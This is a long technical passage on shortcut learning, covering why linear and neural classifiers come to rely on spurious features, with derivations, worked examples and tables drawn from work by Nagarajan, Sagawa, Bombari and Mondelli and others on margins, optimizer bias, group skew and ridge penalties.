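The calculations so far give every coordinate the same scale. Suppose instead that the core coordinate equals s times y, so that it is always right but takes the values s and −s. The core-only classifier then has a margin of s, and the vote is sure to beat it when

D > (s + √(2 ln(n/δ)))² / c².

A smaller core feature lowers the threshold. At s = 0.1 about 2,100 coordinates are enough, compared with 3,000 at s = 1. The threshold never drops below about 2,000, however small the core feature is, because the vote has a positive margin only if it classifies every training example correctly.

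The max-margin mixture also changes, with its core and spurious weights in the ratio s to m*. On new data, the core contributes s² for every m* units of noise, so the error at p = 1/2 is Φ(−s²/m*). The table uses D = 10,000 and m* = 10.

| Scale of the core coordinate, s | D at which the vote is sure to win | Error at p = 0.50 | Error at p = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,100 | 50% | nearly 100% |
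| 1 | 3,000 | 46% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 5,600 | 18% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 8,900 | 0.6% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 20,900 | nearly 0% | about 20% |

The row for s = 5 shows why comparing two classifiers isn't enough. The vote still has the larger margin at D = 10,000, but the max-margin mixture gives the core enough weight to be right on more than 99% of examples when the cues lose their edge. That weight no longer protects the mixture when the edges reverse.

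Multiplying a coordinate by five adds no information, so this dependence on scale comes from the training method rather than the evidence in the data. The usual rescaling of every input to the same variance doesn't remove it, since all the coordinates in the running example already have variance 1. To enlarge the core coordinate, one would have to know which one it is.

A single large spurious coordinate can do similar harm. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023, *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with one perfect feature of scale 1, one spurious coordinate of scale 10 that was right 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of noise. At test time the spurious coordinate was right only 10% of the time, and accuracy was below 40%. They prove that under such conditions the max-margin classifier depends more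 on the spurious coordinate than on the perfect feature. It uses the spurious coordinate for the roughly 900 examples where that coordinate is right, and fits the exceptions with noise. In the running example, the unit-length vote also has a typical size of 10, but it adds up coordinates of scale 1 and leaves no exceptions to fit.

Puli and colleagues conclude that the problem is the goal of large margins, and propose loss functions that favour equal margins on all examples. They prove that if there are fewer coordinates than examples, a linear classifier with exactly equal margins must use the perfect feature alone. This guarantee doesn't apply to the running example, where coordinates outnumber examples ten to one. Many weightings of the spurious coordinates alone give every training example in it the same margin, and one of them has a margin of about 9.9. Equal margins therefore can't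 identify the core coordinate unless the training set is larger than the number of spurious dimensions.

### Cues with correlated errors

The derivation of m assumes that the cues are independent. If they aren't, the noise in the vote doesn't stay near 1. For example, ten thousand copies of one coordinate are all wrong on the same 450 or so training examples. No weighting of the copies can fit those examples, so m* is negative and the max-margin classifier uses only the core coordinate, at any D.

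Spurious cues can also dominate when they are correlated with the label in only part of the training set. In the earlier example with daylight and dusk, each cue is right 60% of the time in daylight and 50% at dusk. An equal vote gets about half of the dusk pictures wrong, so it has a negative margin and Proposition 1 doesn't apply. But a training set of 1,000 has only about 500 dusk pictures, and 10,000 coordinates are more than enough to memorise them. The best spurious-only classifier therefore has a margin of about 4, and the max-margin mixture still gives the spurious block about four times the weight of the core. With a million training pictures, half of them taken at dusk, memorising would be impossible and the max-margin classifier would not use the cues.

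So predicting what training will do requires knowing both the effective number of cues, which limits the accuracy of a vote, and the number of coordinates relative to the number of training examples.

### Which norm the training method favours

So far, "unit length" has meant that the weights have an L2 norm of 1, so their squares add up to 1. This favours the spurious block, because weights spread evenly over D coordinates then sum to √D, compared with 1 for a single coordinate, and the output can be far larger.

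The result is the opposite under the L1 norm, where the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. A classifier's average margin on the training set is then at most a weighted average of each coordinate's agreement with the label. The core coordinate has an agreement of 1, while the best of the 10,000 spurious ones has about 0.22. Moving any weight from the core to a spurious coordinate lowers the average margin below 1, and the smallest margin can't exceed the average. The classifier with the largest L1 margin therefore uses only the core coordinate, however large D is.

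The training method determines which of these norms applies. Steepest descent methods each take the best step of a given length, as measured in some norm. *Watch Your Step* (2026) summarises a result that, on linear models, each method maximises the margin for that same norm. Gradient descent corresponds to L2, and methods that change one weight at a time, such as some forms of boosting, correspond to L1.

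Most large networks are trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that for linear classifiers Adam maximises the L∞ margin, which limits only the size of the largest weight. The core coordinate and all 10,000 spurious ones can therefore have the maximum weight at the same time. The core then has one of 10,001 equal weights, whereas under gradient descent it has roughly a tenth of the spurious block's weight. With Adam, the error at p = 1/2 is close to 50%. According to linear theory, Adam should therefore do worse than gradient descent when there are many weak cues.

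It's uncertain how far this applies in practice. Adam normally includes a small constant to prevent division by zero, and earlier work found that with this constant it reaches the L2 solution after very long training. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits with Adam's default settings. Just after training accuracy reached 100%, Adam behaved like sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount. This supports the L∞ account for training runs of ordinary length. *Watch Your Step* adds that the bias also depends on how the step size changes during training.

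Other evidence from networks points in the opposite direction. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with Adam were more robust to spurious features than those trained with stochastic gradient descent. The paper's explanation is that networks trained with gradient descent learn simple, nearly linear rules, whereas those trained with Adam learn a richer set of features. This can help when the core feature is complicated and the spurious one is simple, but in the running example both are linear, so Adam has no such advantage. The two results concern different problems, and neither establishes how Adam treats thousands of weak cues in a real network.

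### How long training has to last

Gradient descent approaches the max-margin direction only at a rate of about 1/log t, so a result about the limit might not apply to a real training run. In the running example, this slow convergence matters little because the first step already gives nearly the same classifier as the limit.

If all the weights start at zero, every training example has the same influence on the first step, so each weight moves in proportion to the average product of its coordinate and the label. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the result for a single spurious feature, and the same calculation works for many. That average is 1 for the core coordinate and about 0.1 for each spurious one. The core coordinate therefore has by far the largest single weight, but the 10,000 spurious weights together have a length about 10.5 times as large. After infinitely many steps they are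 still about 10 times as large, so neither stopping early nor training for longer gives protection.

Adam's first step moves each weight by the same amount, in the direction that lowers the loss. About 9,993 of the 10,000 spurious coordinates agree with the label more often than not in the training set, so after this step nearly all of them have the same weight as the core coordinate.

With fewer spurious coordinates, the length of training does matter. At D = 100, the spurious weights after one step of gradient descent have about the same total length as the core weight. If the edges then reverse, the two contributions cancel on average and the classifier is right about half the time. But 100 weak cues can't fit 1,000 training examples by themselves, so m* is negative and the max-margin classifier uses only the core coordinate. Gradient descent would eventually remove the classifier's dependence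 on the spurious cues, but at the logarithmic rate this could take far longer than any practical training run.

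## Failures that do not need many spurious dimensions

With a single spurious coordinate, the running example becomes a four-point dataset that Nagarajan and colleagues use as a test case. The core coordinate equals y. The spurious coordinate equals yB with probability p and −yB otherwise, where B is its scale. The four points correspond to photographs of cows and camels, each on grass or sand. Examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label form the majority, and the rest form the minority.

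The max-margin classifier gives the spurious coordinate zero weight here. Let a and b be the core and spurious weights of a unit-length classifier. The label times the output is a + bB on every majority example and a − bB on every minority example. The margin is therefore a − |b|B, which is largest when b = 0. The value of p makes no difference as long as the training set contains at least one minority example, so one minority example among 1,000 has the same effect as 450.

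The vote over 10,000 cues avoids this obstacle because it is right on every training example. A single cue that is right 55% or even 95% of the time is wrong on a minority of examples, so something else must explain why classifiers rely on it. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for explanations in tasks they made as easy as possible. The core features always determine the label and keep the same distribution at test time. The spurious feature is one two-valued coordinate, separate from the core features and independent of them given the label. These conditions rule out the many-cue argument, yet ordinary training still fails on these tasks. They trace the failures to two kinds of imbalance in the training data, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

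### Geometric skew

In the four-point dataset, every example is equally easy to classify from the core feature, but real photographs vary in how clearly they show an animal's shape. Suppose that most cows stand on grass, at (1, 2), where the horizontal coordinate is again the shape and the vertical one the background. A few cows stand on sand but have unusually clear shapes, at (5, −2). The camels are at the opposite points, (−1, −2) and (−5, 2). A classifier that uses only shape has a margin of 1. The diagonal classifier, with weights (1, 1)/√2, puts both kinds of cow 3/√2 (about 2.12) from the decision boundary, which is the largest possible margin. But it classifies a new cow at (1, −2), with an ordinary shape and a sandy background, as a camel.

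Adding one such cow to the training set would make the max-margin classifier ignore the background again. The number of minority examples therefore matters only indirectly, because a small minority is less likely to include a hard example.

The general argument describes the max-margin classifier as the shortest weights that achieve a margin of at least 1, which is equivalent to fixing the length of the weights and maximising the margin. Nagarajan and colleagues measured this shortest length for handwritten digits, using only core features, and found that it grew with the number of training images. They found the same for small colour photographs. They suspect that larger datasets contain rarer and harder examples, but they treat the growth as an observation and don't explain it.

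Let ‖w_all‖ be the length of the shortest core weights that fit the whole training set, and ‖w_min‖ the length of the shortest that fit the minority alone. Take B = 1. A spurious weight of 1 gives every majority example a margin of 1 without any core weights. It gives every minority example a margin of −1, so the core weights must add 2 to each, which requires a length of 2‖w_min‖. The total length is √(1 + 4‖w_min‖²), provided these core weights don't reduce any majority example's margin below 1. If ‖w_min‖ is much smaller than ‖w_all‖, this total is less than ‖w_all‖, the length needed without the spurious feature.

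Theorem 1 of the paper turns this into bounds on the spurious weight:

1 − 2√(‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖/‖w_min‖ − 1.

This informal version leaves out correction terms that are small unless the spurious feature has a very small scale. When the spurious feature is almost always right in training, the minority group is tiny, so the ratio ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ is near 0 and the spurious weight is at least about 1. Reversing the feature then subtracts at least about 2 from an output that was typically near 1, which makes the prediction wrong. When the feature is right only half the time, the two groups are equally large, the ratio is close to 1 and the upper bound pushes the spurious weight towards 0. In the four-point dataset the ratio is exactly 1, so the weight is exactly 0.

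Between these extremes the bounds are loose, as the paper acknowledges. For a ratio of 0.1 they are 0.37 and 9, and above a ratio of 1/4 the lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The proof gives a better lower bound, 1 − 2‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖ apart from the correction terms, which is 0.8 for a ratio of 0.1.

In one experiment, a classifier failed because of a single spurious feature among only 20. Nagarajan and colleagues used data on people's height, weight and habits to train linear classifiers to separate lower from higher levels of obesity. In the original data, a preference for public transport agreed with the label about 47% of the time. The max-margin classifier gave this feature almost no weight (0.008 of the weight vector's length) and made no mistakes on the test set. They then selected a training set in which the feature agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed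 for 10, and its share of the weight rose to 0.12. Accuracy was 99.5% on test examples where the feature agreed with the label and 57.2% where it didn't. The selected training set was about half the size of the original, but having less data would not explain why nearly all the errors were on examples where the feature disagreed with the label.

The evidence for neural networks is less direct, because a network has no equally simple margin. In one test, a coloured line matched the class of the picture in half of the training examples, and a network's accuracy fell by at least 10 percentage points when that relation changed. The paper measured how far the weights moved from their starting values as a substitute for their length. This distance grew with the size of the training set, but under one training schedule it levelled off because the step size shrank.

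### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can rely on a spurious feature for a long time even when the max-margin classifier ignores it. In the four-point dataset, the average product of each coordinate and the label determines the first step from zero weights. This average is 1 for the core coordinate and (2p − 1)B for the spurious one, so the first step gives the spurious feature a positive weight whenever p is above 1/2.

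For B = 1, Nagarajan and colleagues solve the rest of the training exactly. They use very small steps and exponential loss, which behaves much like logistic loss. After training time t (roughly the number of steps times their size), the weights satisfy

w_core + w_sp = ln(1 + 2pt) and w_core − w_sp = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The spurious weight never shrinks but rises to a maximum of ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.10 at p = 0.55 and 1.47 at p = 0.95. Its influence fades only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t.

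| Training time t | Spurious weight ÷ core weight, p = 0.55 | Spurious weight ÷ core weight, p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.11 |

A single cue at the standard p = 0.55 therefore does almost no harm. At p = 0.95, the spurious weight is still substantial after long training, but simply reversing the feature causes no mistakes in this dataset because the core weight is always larger. At t = 1,000, the reversed feature would have to be more than four times as large as in training to change the answer. In tasks with weaker or more varied core features, a much smaller reversed feature would make some examples fail.

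Theorem 2 extends the result to any of the easy tasks without a geometric skew. For large t, and up to constant factors, the ratio of the spurious part of the output to the core part lies between

ln[(1 + p)/(1 + √(p(1 − p)))] / ln t and ln[p/(1 − p)] / ln t.

Both bounds are zero at p = 1/2 and increase with p. Earlier theory gave a rate of 1/ln t, but it didn't explain why the delay depends on the strength of the correlation.

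Nagarajan and colleagues isolated this effect in neural networks by creating a statistical skew without a geometric one. They took 30,000 pictures of digits and made two versions of each, with an added channel that agreed with the label in one version and disagreed in the other. In this control set of 60,000 pictures, the channel did not predict the label. They then made a second set by adding copies of the agreeing pictures until these outnumbered the others ten to one, which gave 330,000 pictures. Copies add no new points, so they can't change the max-margin classifier. But the network trained on the second set was more vulnerable to changes in the spurious channel than the one trained on the control set. Within each picture, all the pixels in that channel had the same value, so the spurious feature had only one dimension.

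A version with colour photographs and a coloured line gave the same result, but this time even the network trained on the balanced control set was not fully robust. The paper suggests that networks may have further causes of failure that the linear theory misses.

### Large models and memorised minorities

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) study a model in which, unlike in the easy tasks, the core features don't always determine the label. One core coordinate equals the label plus noise, and one spurious coordinate equals a spurious attribute plus much less noise. The attribute matches the label for most training examples. The other N coordinates are pure noise. When N is much larger than the number of training examples, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Training can then correct the output on one example through that example's noise, with almost no effect on the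 others, which the paper calls memorising the example.

A small calculation shows why training might memorise the minority. Take 1,000 training examples, 50 of them in the minority, and let σ² be the squared length of each example's noise part. If these noise parts are exactly perpendicular, raising one example's margin by m adds m²/σ² to the squared length of the weights. Suppose the spurious coordinate has no noise and a weight of 1, so the 950 majority examples already have a margin of 1. The 50 minority examples have a margin of −1, and raising each by 2 adds a total of 50 × 2²/σ² = 200/σ² to the squared length.

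If the core coordinate instead has a weight of 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1, label times output scatters around 1, so about half of the examples fall short of a margin of 1. The average squared shortfall is 1/2, which gives a total of 500/σ². Choosing the two weights optimally reduces the totals to about 190/σ² for the spurious strategy and 460/σ² for the core strategy. The spurious strategy keeps the smaller total until the minority exceeds about 13% of the data. In the running example, the core coordinate is never wrong, so using it leaves nothing to memorise and the comparison comes out differently.

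Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this under strict conditions. The training set must have at least 100 minority examples and at least 2,000 majority examples for each of them, which makes more than 200,000 in total. The variance of the core noise must be at least 1, that of the spurious noise must be below about 0.004 at this size, and the noise coordinates must not be too large. For large enough N, the max-margin classifier is then wrong on at least two thirds of the worst group. Training that gives each group equal total weight keeps the worst-group error below one quarter when there are no noise coordinates, the spurious feature is noise-free and data is unlimited.

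That equal weighting, called reweighting, is important for interpreting the experiments. The paper used CelebA, where the label is blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender, and the pictures of birds against land or water, known as Waterbirds. It also used the simulation with 100 spurious coordinates. The number of spurious coordinates stayed the same while the model grew. These were the worst-group test errors in 2020:

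| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted | Large models, reweighted | Any size, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% or more | about 44% |
| Simulation | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

A small model can't memorise the minority examples, and reweighting makes errors on them count heavily in the loss, so the model has to use the core features. A large model can fit every example, and reweighting doesn't change the max-margin classifier. Larger models did better on average in all three cases, so the problem didn't show up in average accuracy. In the simulation, increasing model size no longer did harm when the two groups were the same size or when noise replaced the spurious signal.

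Discarding data worked better than reweighting it. Sagawa and colleagues removed majority examples at random until all groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of CelebA. A large model trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted model's. In the calculation above, removing majority examples helps the core strategy by leaving it fewer examples to correct.

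Later work confirmed that discarding majority data helps, but disputed that larger models are generally worse for minorities. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) varied the size of image and language models under ordinary training, without group labels. Larger models never did worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. Pre-trained models improved consistently with size on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. This is compatible with the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found under reweighting, but it conflicts with their finding that size made little difference under ordinary training. One possible reason for the conflict is that Sagawa and colleagues enlarged their Waterbirds model by adding random combinations of features from a fixed pre-trained network, whereas a larger pre-trained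 network can also supply better core features.

*How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) analyses a regression model with two groups and finds that over-parameterisation generally improves or stabilises performance on the minority group. It also proves that discarding majority data helps over-parameterised models. The theory was still unsettled in 2026, when *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues) listed both positive and negative results on over-parameterisation under distribution shift.

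The noise coordinates in this model have no relation to the label and keep the same distribution at test time, so they are not spurious dimensions. They do harm only by making it easy to memorise exceptions to the spurious rule. In the running example, by contrast, the same 10,000 coordinates both carry the edge and let the classifier fit chance patterns.

### Features that carry no information about the label

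Failures can also involve a feature that seems unrelated to the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted pictures of cats and dogs independently of the animal, making 99.9% of the training pictures bluish and the rest greenish. On a test set of greenish pictures, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 points. They attribute the drop to a less visible feature that did predict the label. Each picture appeared in both the blue and the green channel, at different strengths, so the difference between the channels was itself a picture of the animal, with its sign reversed in greenish pictures. A classifier that used this difference would be right on all but about 20 of the training pictures. This is a geometric skew, and the failure did shrink when 10% of the training pictures were greenish.

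*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a failure that needs no hidden correlation. In its model, the core features predict the label perfectly. The background features are separate from the core features and independent of the label, so they aren't spurious by the usual definition. They are positive in training and negative at test time.

The cause is the ReLU, a common non-linear unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Take one core coordinate, equal to +1 for cows and −1 for camels, and one background coordinate, equal to 1 in every training picture. A unit that responds to cows is switched on for the cow input (1, 1). Each cow pushes the unit's weights towards (1, 1), so the background weight grows along with the core weight. A linear unit would also learn from the camels, which would push its weights in the direction (1, −1), so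 the two background pushes would cancel. But the ReLU unit is switched off for camels, so they don't change its weights. In the same way, a unit for camels ends up with weights proportional to (−1, 1).

With these weights, the network computes ReLU(core + background) − ReLU(−core + background), which is 2 for a training cow and −2 for a training camel. If the background changes from 1 to −1, both units switch off for both animals. The output is then always 0, and the information in the core coordinate is lost.

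Zhang and colleagues prove that this happens in a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent, with a large random batch of new examples at each step. The in-distribution loss approaches zero while the out-of-distribution loss doesn't, even with a penalty on large weights. If linear units replace the ReLUs, the background weights stay negligible. The theorem assumes many background features, though somewhat fewer than core features, but the two-coordinate example shows that the mechanism needs only one background feature.

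Their main experiment started from CLIP, which is unusually robust to changes in pictures. They trained new networks with the same architecture to reproduce CLIP's internal representation (the list of numbers it computes for each picture) on the ImageNet training set, then trained a linear classifier on each representation. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet and the average accuracy over five shifted test sets, which include sketches and objects in unusual settings.

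| Architecture | CLIP, ImageNet | Copy, ImageNet | CLIP, shifted | Copy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 70.4% | 69.9% | 39.4% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 72.3% | 72.3% | 45.3% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 60.6% | 48.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.4% | 73.6% | 57.6% | 37.1% |

The three ResNet copies match CLIP on ImageNet but lose 8 to 12 points on the shifted sets. (The ViT copy is worse in distribution too, so its result is harder to interpret.) Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations can't explain this gap, because any such correlations in CLIP's representation should affect the original and the copy equally.

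The argument isn't conclusive, because a copy could use the background to predict CLIP's representation of ImageNet photographs, and that relation could fail for sketches. This would be an ordinary spurious correlation, with the representation in place of the label. The experiment shows that a good training target isn't enough to produce a robust network, but it doesn't identify feature contamination as the reason. The paper's measurements of individual units are more direct evidence about the mechanism. After training, most units responded strongly to only a few classes, as the theory requires.

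An earlier experiment suggests that the effect of feature contamination is sometimes too small to matter. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every training picture, regardless of class, and changed the line's brightness at test time. Accuracy fell by at least 27 points. When they blanked out the rest of that channel, so that the line no longer overlapped with a faint copy of the picture, changing the brightness did not reduce accuracy. Feature contamination would predict some loss of accuracy here too, although a single line may be too small a part of the picture to switch many units off.

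### Telling the causes apart

All of these failures can look the same on an ordinary test, with high accuracy in distribution and low accuracy after a shift. Changing the data or the model in a controlled way can distinguish them.

| Cause | What it requires | Observation that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Many weak cues | Many cues with nearly independent errors | Removing most of the cues, without changing the edge of the rest, restores accuracy |
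| Geometric skew | A minority that is easier to fit than the whole dataset | New, harder minority examples help, but copies of the existing ones leave the max-margin classifier unchanged |
| Statistical skew | Groups of unequal size and limited training time | Copies of minority examples help, and so, slowly, does longer training |
| Memorised minority | An imperfect core feature and spare parameters | The model fits the minority in training but fails on new minority examples, and discarding majority data helps more than reweighting |
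| Feature contamination | Non-linear units | Shifting a feature unrelated to the label harms a ReLU network but not a linear one trained on the same data |

The categories overlap. Memorising the minority is a kind of geometric skew, because it relies on a few exceptions being easier to fit than the whole dataset. A real training set can also have both a geometric and a statistical skew, so copying minority examples would remove only part of the problem.

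Most of these tests require knowing which examples belong to the minority. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a possible way to find them from how label times output changes during training. In the paper's simplified model, this quantity always grows at a slowing rate for majority examples. For a minority example, the growth can speed up if the example's spurious part outweighs its core part. Growth also slows for minority examples with a strong core part, though less than for comparable majority examples, so a search for accelerating growth would miss them.

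## When spreading a spurious feature over more dimensions weakens it

In the running example, each added spurious coordinate has a variance of 1 and adds its own evidence about the label, so going from 100 coordinates to 10,000 multiplies both the total spurious variance and the evidence by 100. Adding dimensions does not always increase either one. A meadow has a limited amount of contrast, and describing it with more coordinates may only divide that contrast among them. The evidence may also be limited, if each added detail makes the others less informative.

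### Four ways to add dimensions

Ridge regression predicts the label with a weighted sum of the inputs. It chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. Small-scale inputs need large weights to have much effect on the prediction, so the penalty reduces how much the model relies on them.

To measure reliance on a spurious feature, Bombari and Mondelli attach the spurious part of one example to the core part of an unrelated one, such as a boat's blue background to a truck. Their measure C (unrelated to the edge c) is the covariance between the model's output on this composite and the label of the example that supplied the spurious part. If C is positive, the blue background pushes the output towards "boat". A model that ignores the spurious part has C = 0.

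Suppose the core coordinate equals y, each spurious coordinate is s or −s with edge c, and data are unlimited. By symmetry, all the spurious weights are equal. Let a be the core weight and b the length of the list of spurious weights. The spurious block then adds kb on average to label times output, where k = sc√D, and adds noise with variance vb², where v = s²(1 − c²). Ridge regression minimises

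(1 − a − kb)² + vb² + λ(a² + b²),

and setting the derivatives to zero gives

C = kb = λk² / ((1 + λ)(v + λ) + λk²).

D matters mainly through k², which is the squared edge times the total spurious variance, s²D.

The table starts from 100 coordinates with s = 1, c = 0.1 and λ = 1, where C is 0.20. "Evidence" means the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the equal vote, c²D/(1 − c²).

| Held fixed as D grows | C at D = 1,000 | C at D = 10,000 | Accuracy at D = 10,000 if the edges reverse |
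|---|---|---|---|
| Variance and edge of each coordinate | 0.72 | 0.96 | nearly 0% |
| Total variance, edge of each coordinate | 0.31 | 0.33 | 54% |
| Variance of each coordinate, total evidence | 0.20 | 0.20 | 84% |
| Total variance, total evidence | 0.04 | 0.005 | nearly 100% |

At D = 100, accuracy after a reversal is 82%. The usual argument holds in the first row, which is the running example. When a fixed total variance is divided among the dimensions (second row), C still rises because the noise of the separate cues averages out, but it levels off at 1/3, which limits the damage. Dividing only the evidence doesn't change C. More dimensions make the spurious feature weaker than it was at D = 100 only in the last row, where both totals stay fixed.

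Rescaling every input to a variance of 1, a common preprocessing step, can remove this protection because it turns the second row into the first and the fourth into the third. An in-distribution test wouldn't reveal the harm, since in the first row the squared error on ordinary data falls from 0.20 to 0.01 as D grows from 100 to 10,000.

### The spectrum of the spurious feature

Bombari and Mondelli extend this calculation to core and spurious features with d coordinates each and almost any covariance matrix Σ. The label is a weighted sum of the core coordinates plus noise. For Gaussian data, with n and d large and of similar size, they prove that C is close to

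θᵀΣ(Σ + τI)⁻¹PΣθ.

Here θ holds the true weights, which are zero on the spurious part, and P keeps only the spurious coordinates. The number τ is an effective ridge strength, which solves

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹Σ).

With unlimited data the right-hand side is zero, so τ = λ and the formula reduces to the one for the ridge example.

They then bound C using two properties of the spurious feature. One is the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix, M, which is high when a few directions hold most of the variance. Bombari and Mondelli treat this as a sign of simplicity, as with a uniform blue background. The other comes from the Schur complement,

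Σ_ss − Σ_sc Σ_cc⁻¹ Σ_cs,

where the subscripts s and c mark the spurious and core blocks of Σ. For Gaussian data this is the covariance that remains in the spurious feature once the core feature is known. If a digit's colour and shape have a correlation of α, for example, it is 1 − α². Let m be its smallest eigenvalue. When the core coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the predictable part of the label also has variance 1, C is at most τ(M − m)/m.

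In the ridge example, (M − m)/m equals the evidence of the equal vote, so the bound is the same for the first two rows of the table, although C is 0.96 in one and 0.33 in the other. The bound is an upper limit, so a high value doesn't mean that the model relies on the feature.

The experiment with artificial data keeps the total variance fixed. It uses 400 core and 400 spurious coordinates, 2,000 examples and λ = 1. The label depends on one core direction, which is correlated with one spurious direction. C rises as that spurious direction takes a larger share of the variance. Under the paper's formula, C is about 0.14 when all the spurious directions have equal variance, 0.33 when the correlated one has twice the average variance, and 0.53 when it has four times the average.

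Much of this increase comes from the correlation between the linked core and spurious directions, which rises from 0.71 to 0.87 when the variance doubles because the design holds the Schur complement fixed. If that correlation stayed at 0.71, the same formula would give a C of 0.20 instead of 0.33. Concentrating the variance still increases reliance, but by less than it appears to in the experiment.

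An experiment on photographs has a similar problem. Bombari and Mondelli took 10,000 small pictures of boats and trucks, treated the middle 22 by 22 pixels as the core feature and added random noise to the background. More noise flattened the background's spectrum and lowered C, but it also hid the background. The experiment therefore can't show whether C fell because the variance was more spread out or because information was lost.

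### Tuning for accuracy increases reliance

Increasing the ridge penalty can raise or lower C. With no penalty and more examples than coordinates, C is zero on average, because least squares recovers the true weights apart from random error. A moderate penalty makes the model spread its weight over anything that correlates with the label. A very strong penalty shrinks the whole output, including the spurious part. These values were calculated from the two formulas for C and test loss, using the default settings of the artificial experiment (n = 2,000, with a linked direction of variance 2).

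| Ridge strength λ | In-distribution loss, minus label noise | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.11 |

The in-distribution loss is lowest near λ = 0.1, where C is well above zero and still rising. Choosing λ on ordinary validation data would therefore select a model that relies on the spurious feature. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this happens whenever the core coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance and n is large enough compared with d. For the settings in the table, their proof needs about 230,000 examples, but the trade-off clearly appears with far fewer, so the condition is much stricter than necessary.

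C also limits how well a model can do out of distribution. If the outputs and the noise-free labels both have mean 0 and variance 1, the squared error on composites is at least 2 − 2√(1 − C²). This lower bound is 0.09 at C = 0.3 and 1.13 at C = 0.9.

### Over-parameterisation acts like a ridge penalty

Neural networks can rely on spurious features even without a penalty. Bombari and Mondelli trained two-layer networks on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, and C stayed clearly above zero as λ approached zero. They explain this with a random features model that uses N random combinations of the input. When N is much larger than n, they prove that its predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original input with strength

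(2d/n)(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/N)(λ/μ₁²),

where μ₁ measures the linear part of the model's activation function and μ̃ the non-linear part.

The first term remains when λ = 0, so a model with no explicit penalty still behaves as if it had one. For d = 400 and n = 2,000, this hidden penalty is about 0.05 with a tanh activation and about 0.005 with a nearly linear one. In the artificial experiment, these correspond to C values of about 0.16 and 0.02. Since the first term doesn't contain N, widening an already very wide model without an explicit penalty makes no difference. This mechanism is separate from the memorisation of minority examples, and it needs no special treatment of groups.

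### Larger features without more dimensions

Copying a cue only makes it larger. In the ridge example, making 100 copies of each of the original 100 cues raises C from 0.20 to 0.33, and more copies can't raise it above 0.34. By contrast, 10,000 independent cues give a C of 0.96. If λ is close to zero and data are unlimited, copying has almost no effect.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of enlargement in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They hid two features in inputs of 100 numbers. The core feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time, and the shortcut (their term for the spurious feature) did so no more often. Linear models gave the shortcut close to the statistically appropriate weight, even when it was much larger. Networks with ReLU or tanh units gave it too much weight, especially when they were deeper. Similarly, given pictures of a coloured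 circle and a coloured square, an image network favoured whichever object took up more pixels, even when that object's colour was the less reliable cue.

Hermann and colleagues also prove that an approximation of a very wide ReLU network is biased towards larger features and that a linear network isn't. But this bias appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theorem gives little indication of its size, and the experiments are stronger evidence. Hermann and colleagues also found that removing patches of background from the bird pictures improved accuracy on birds with misleading backgrounds. Removing patches reduces both the size and the dimension of the background, so either could explain the improvement.

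### Which feature the network learns first

Simple spurious features might also do harm because networks learn them early. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer ReLU network trained on new random batches at every step. The label is +1 when the first two of the d input coordinates differ and −1 when they match (XOR), so neither coordinate predicts the label alone. The third coordinate is the only spurious one, and it agrees with the label on most examples. The remaining d − 3 coordinates are noise.

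A hidden unit can respond to the third coordinate from the start, but its response to the XOR pattern grows only from whatever slight alignment its random initial weights have with that pattern, which is of order 1/√d. The spurious coordinate therefore starts with an advantage of about a factor of √d, which is 10 at d = 100. In the next phase, the network becomes confident on the majority examples, so they contribute less and less to each step and the network stops learning the XOR rule from them. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, after training long enough to learn XOR if the spurious coordinate were absent.

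The theorem requires the minority's share of the data to shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows. In simulations with d = 100 and a larger minority, the network eventually learned XOR and classified both groups correctly, although some units kept the spurious feature. A simplified model with one hidden unit suggests how long the delay lasts. If the minority's share is r, the XOR weights grow at a rate of 2r(1 − r) ln((1 − r)/r), which is 0.40 when r is 10% and 0.09 when r is 1%.

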